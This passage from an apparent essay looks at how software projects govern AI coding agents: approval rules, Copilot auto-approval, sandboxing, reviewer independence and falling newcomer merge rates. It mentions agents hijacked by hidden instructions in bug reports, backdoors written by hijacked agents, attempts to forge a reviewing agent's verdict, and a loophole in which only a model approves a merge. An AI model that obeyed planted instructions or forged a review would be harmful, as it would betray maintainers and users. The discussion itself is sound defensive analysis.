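Signed records might help most with hijacking. If a record included everything the agent had read, a reviewer or a program could search it for hidden instructions. Publishing all of this would sometimes expose private material, so companies may be unwilling.

A platform can record some of this information without asking the contributor. GitHub knows who asked its Copilot agent for a change, and since June its automatically generated release notes have named that person next to Copilot, according to *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026). GitHub presents this as giving people credit, but naming them also makes the operator easier to find when a change breaks something.

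### Who may approve an agent's change

A company can't turn away its own employees' pull requests as tldraw turns away strangers', so it needs rules for approving them. Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the person who assigned Copilot a task may approve its pull request. If the repository requires approvals, that person's approval doesn't count towards the required number, so someone else has to approve the change too.

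GitHub therefore treats the operator as an author, which seems right because an operator who has steered an agent towards a solution is likely to share its misunderstandings of the task. The rule is stricter than common practice in open source, where the developer who ran an agent is often the only person to examine its work. But the rule works only if GitHub can identify who gave the instructions. If a developer runs a different agent under a separate account, GitHub could count her approval as independent.

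Companies can also require approval from particular people. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a setting that lets a company require, for example, two approvals from its security team for any change to authentication files. A company could also use it to require senior engineers' approval for its riskiest code. The rule applies to any change to the chosen files, whoever wrote it. That suits agents, whose skill varies between kinds of work and whose involvement isn't always visible. Requiring a senior engineer to approve every agent-written change would be harder to enforce and would take up senior engineers' time with minor changes such as spelling corrections.

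Automated review can now replace some human approvals. Copilot's reviews are comments by default and don't count as approvals, but GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that administrators can make them count. Administrators can limit this to certain files, and new commits cancel Copilot's approval just as they cancel a person's. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can reject a change without stopping it, from a gate, which can stop it. The September setting moves Copilot from advisory reviewer towards gate.

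The two GitHub rules could work against each other. In August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests from bots, including Copilot's own agent. If a company requires one approval and lets Copilot's count on those pull requests too, a developer could ask Copilot for a change, get its approval and merge the change. Her own approval still wouldn't count, but no other person would have looked at the code.

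### Limits on what agents can do

Permissions limit the damage an agent can do before anyone reviews its work. GitHub treats Copilot's agent like an outside contributor, so a person must approve a project's automated jobs before they run on the agent's changes. Those jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets. Waiting for approval slows the agent down because it can't see test results until the jobs run. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that lets administrators waive this rule and accept the risk.

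Vercel assumes that attackers may have written anything its agents read. It runs each agent in an isolated environment with only the secrets its task requires, and limits which network addresses the agent can reach. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, without counting success in one class as evidence about another. This is close to Lee and See's advice that trust should be specific to a function. Jarmak also recommends always requiring a minimum level of human approval.

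Such limits replace some of the trust that reviewers used to place in an author's intentions, since a hijacked agent can't leak a password it doesn't have. They do much less to protect against malicious code. A backdoor that a hijacked agent writes in an isolated environment will still work after someone merges it. Vercel therefore has a member of its team approve every merge as a last defence.

### Whether a second model is an independent reviewer

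Vercel's review agent has different instructions and context from the agent that wrote the code, which helps because the reviewer doesn't start with the first agent's assumptions about the task. But models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies, so those mistakes can go undetected no matter how many models review the code.

Suppose an agent writes ten faulty changes, and a second model that reviews them normally catches 80% of faults. If the two models' errors are unrelated, two faulty changes get through. But if half of the faults come from a misunderstanding both models share, such as treating 1900 as a leap year, the reviewer misses all five of those and one of the other five, so six get through. A company that measured the 80% on bugs people had planted wouldn't notice this.

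A second model is more independent when it uses evidence that the first didn't produce. A reviewer that compares the new date code with an established calendar library can catch the error about 1900 even if its own model would have made the same error. Agents that read the same bug report are less independent, because one hidden instruction in it might mislead them both. Some of the real attacks that Nakibly and Babo found were attempts to forge a reviewing agent's verdict.

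People share misconceptions too, and a tired human reviewer may catch less than a good model. Automated review is therefore useful as an additional check, but less so as a replacement for a second person, who may know why the project needs the change and will have to work with the consequences. Before letting a model's approval count on its own, a company could have people re-review a random sample of the changes the model approved to see what it missed.

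### What newcomers lose

Newcomers were doing worse before most of these measures existed. Afroz and colleagues studied 1.2 million pull requests in 294 popular projects from 2023 to 2025. They fitted a statistical model to the first two years and used it to estimate what merge rates would have been in 2025 if earlier patterns had continued. Among people who submitted only once to a project, the 2025 merge rate was 18.18% below the estimate in relative terms. The difference was nine percentage points, which implies a rate of roughly 41% instead of 50%. The rate for recurring contributors was 3.45% lower than expected.

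Extra submissions can't explain most of the drop in the merge rate. One-time contributors sent only 5.84% more pull requests than expected. If projects had rejected every extra pull request and treated the rest as before, the merge rate would have fallen by about 5.5%. So either the typical submission got worse, perhaps because people used AI for changes they would once have written by hand, or maintainers became less willing to accept strangers' work. The figures also imply that projects merged about 13% fewer one-time contributions than expected, so some people who would once have had a change accepted probably didn't.

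The study can't separate these explanations because it has no data on who used AI. It also has no comparison group, so it can't rule out other changes in 2025 as causes. The data end in December 2025, before GitHub's caps and Vouch, so the 18.18% doesn't measure any harm from those restrictions. It is better evidence of the conditions that led projects to adopt them.

The evidence that the cap eases maintainers' workload is weaker. Tindle says that AutoGPT's maintainers want to review pull requests again now that they know an author hasn't just opened five or ten bad ones. Mike McQuaid of the software installer Homebrew says the cap keeps outside contributions at a level the project can handle. GitHub published both comments to promote the feature and gave no figures on review times or merge rates before and after. Still, maintainers are well placed to judge their own workload, and Lamb reports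 that DataFusion introduced limits for the same reason.

Some of these measures hurt newcomers much more than others. A cap may even help them, because one good fix no longer waits behind thirty poor ones from somebody else. Vouching asks them to introduce themselves first, which is harder for people who are shy or don't write English well. A closed project takes their bug reports but gives them no way to show that they can write and maintain code. GitHub concedes that restrictions can disproportionately affect well-meaning first-time contributors.

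Projects that close to outside contributions may lose little code at first, since casual contributors write only a small share of it. The larger risk is that they stop finding future maintainers, and Afroz and colleagues warn that a project can look stable while this happens. Lamb used to give newcomers priority partly for this reason, as an investment in the community. He now thinks AI tools teach programming better than overworked maintainers can, which weakens the case for reviewing beginners' code as a way to teach them. But learning from AI tools doesn't give a project people it can trust with merge rights. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) describes a discussion among fifteen maintainers at the EuroPython conference, who kept returning to the loss of human connection.

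*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found that participation broadened modestly after projects adopted AI tools, although a few people still did most of the reviewing. For a volunteer project with too many submissions, capping submissions and making tests stricter seem a better first step than closing to outside contributions, because someone with a single good change can still submit it. Closing is easier to justify for a company such as Vercel, which can hire its next maintainers, than for a volunteer project, which usually has to find them among its contributors.
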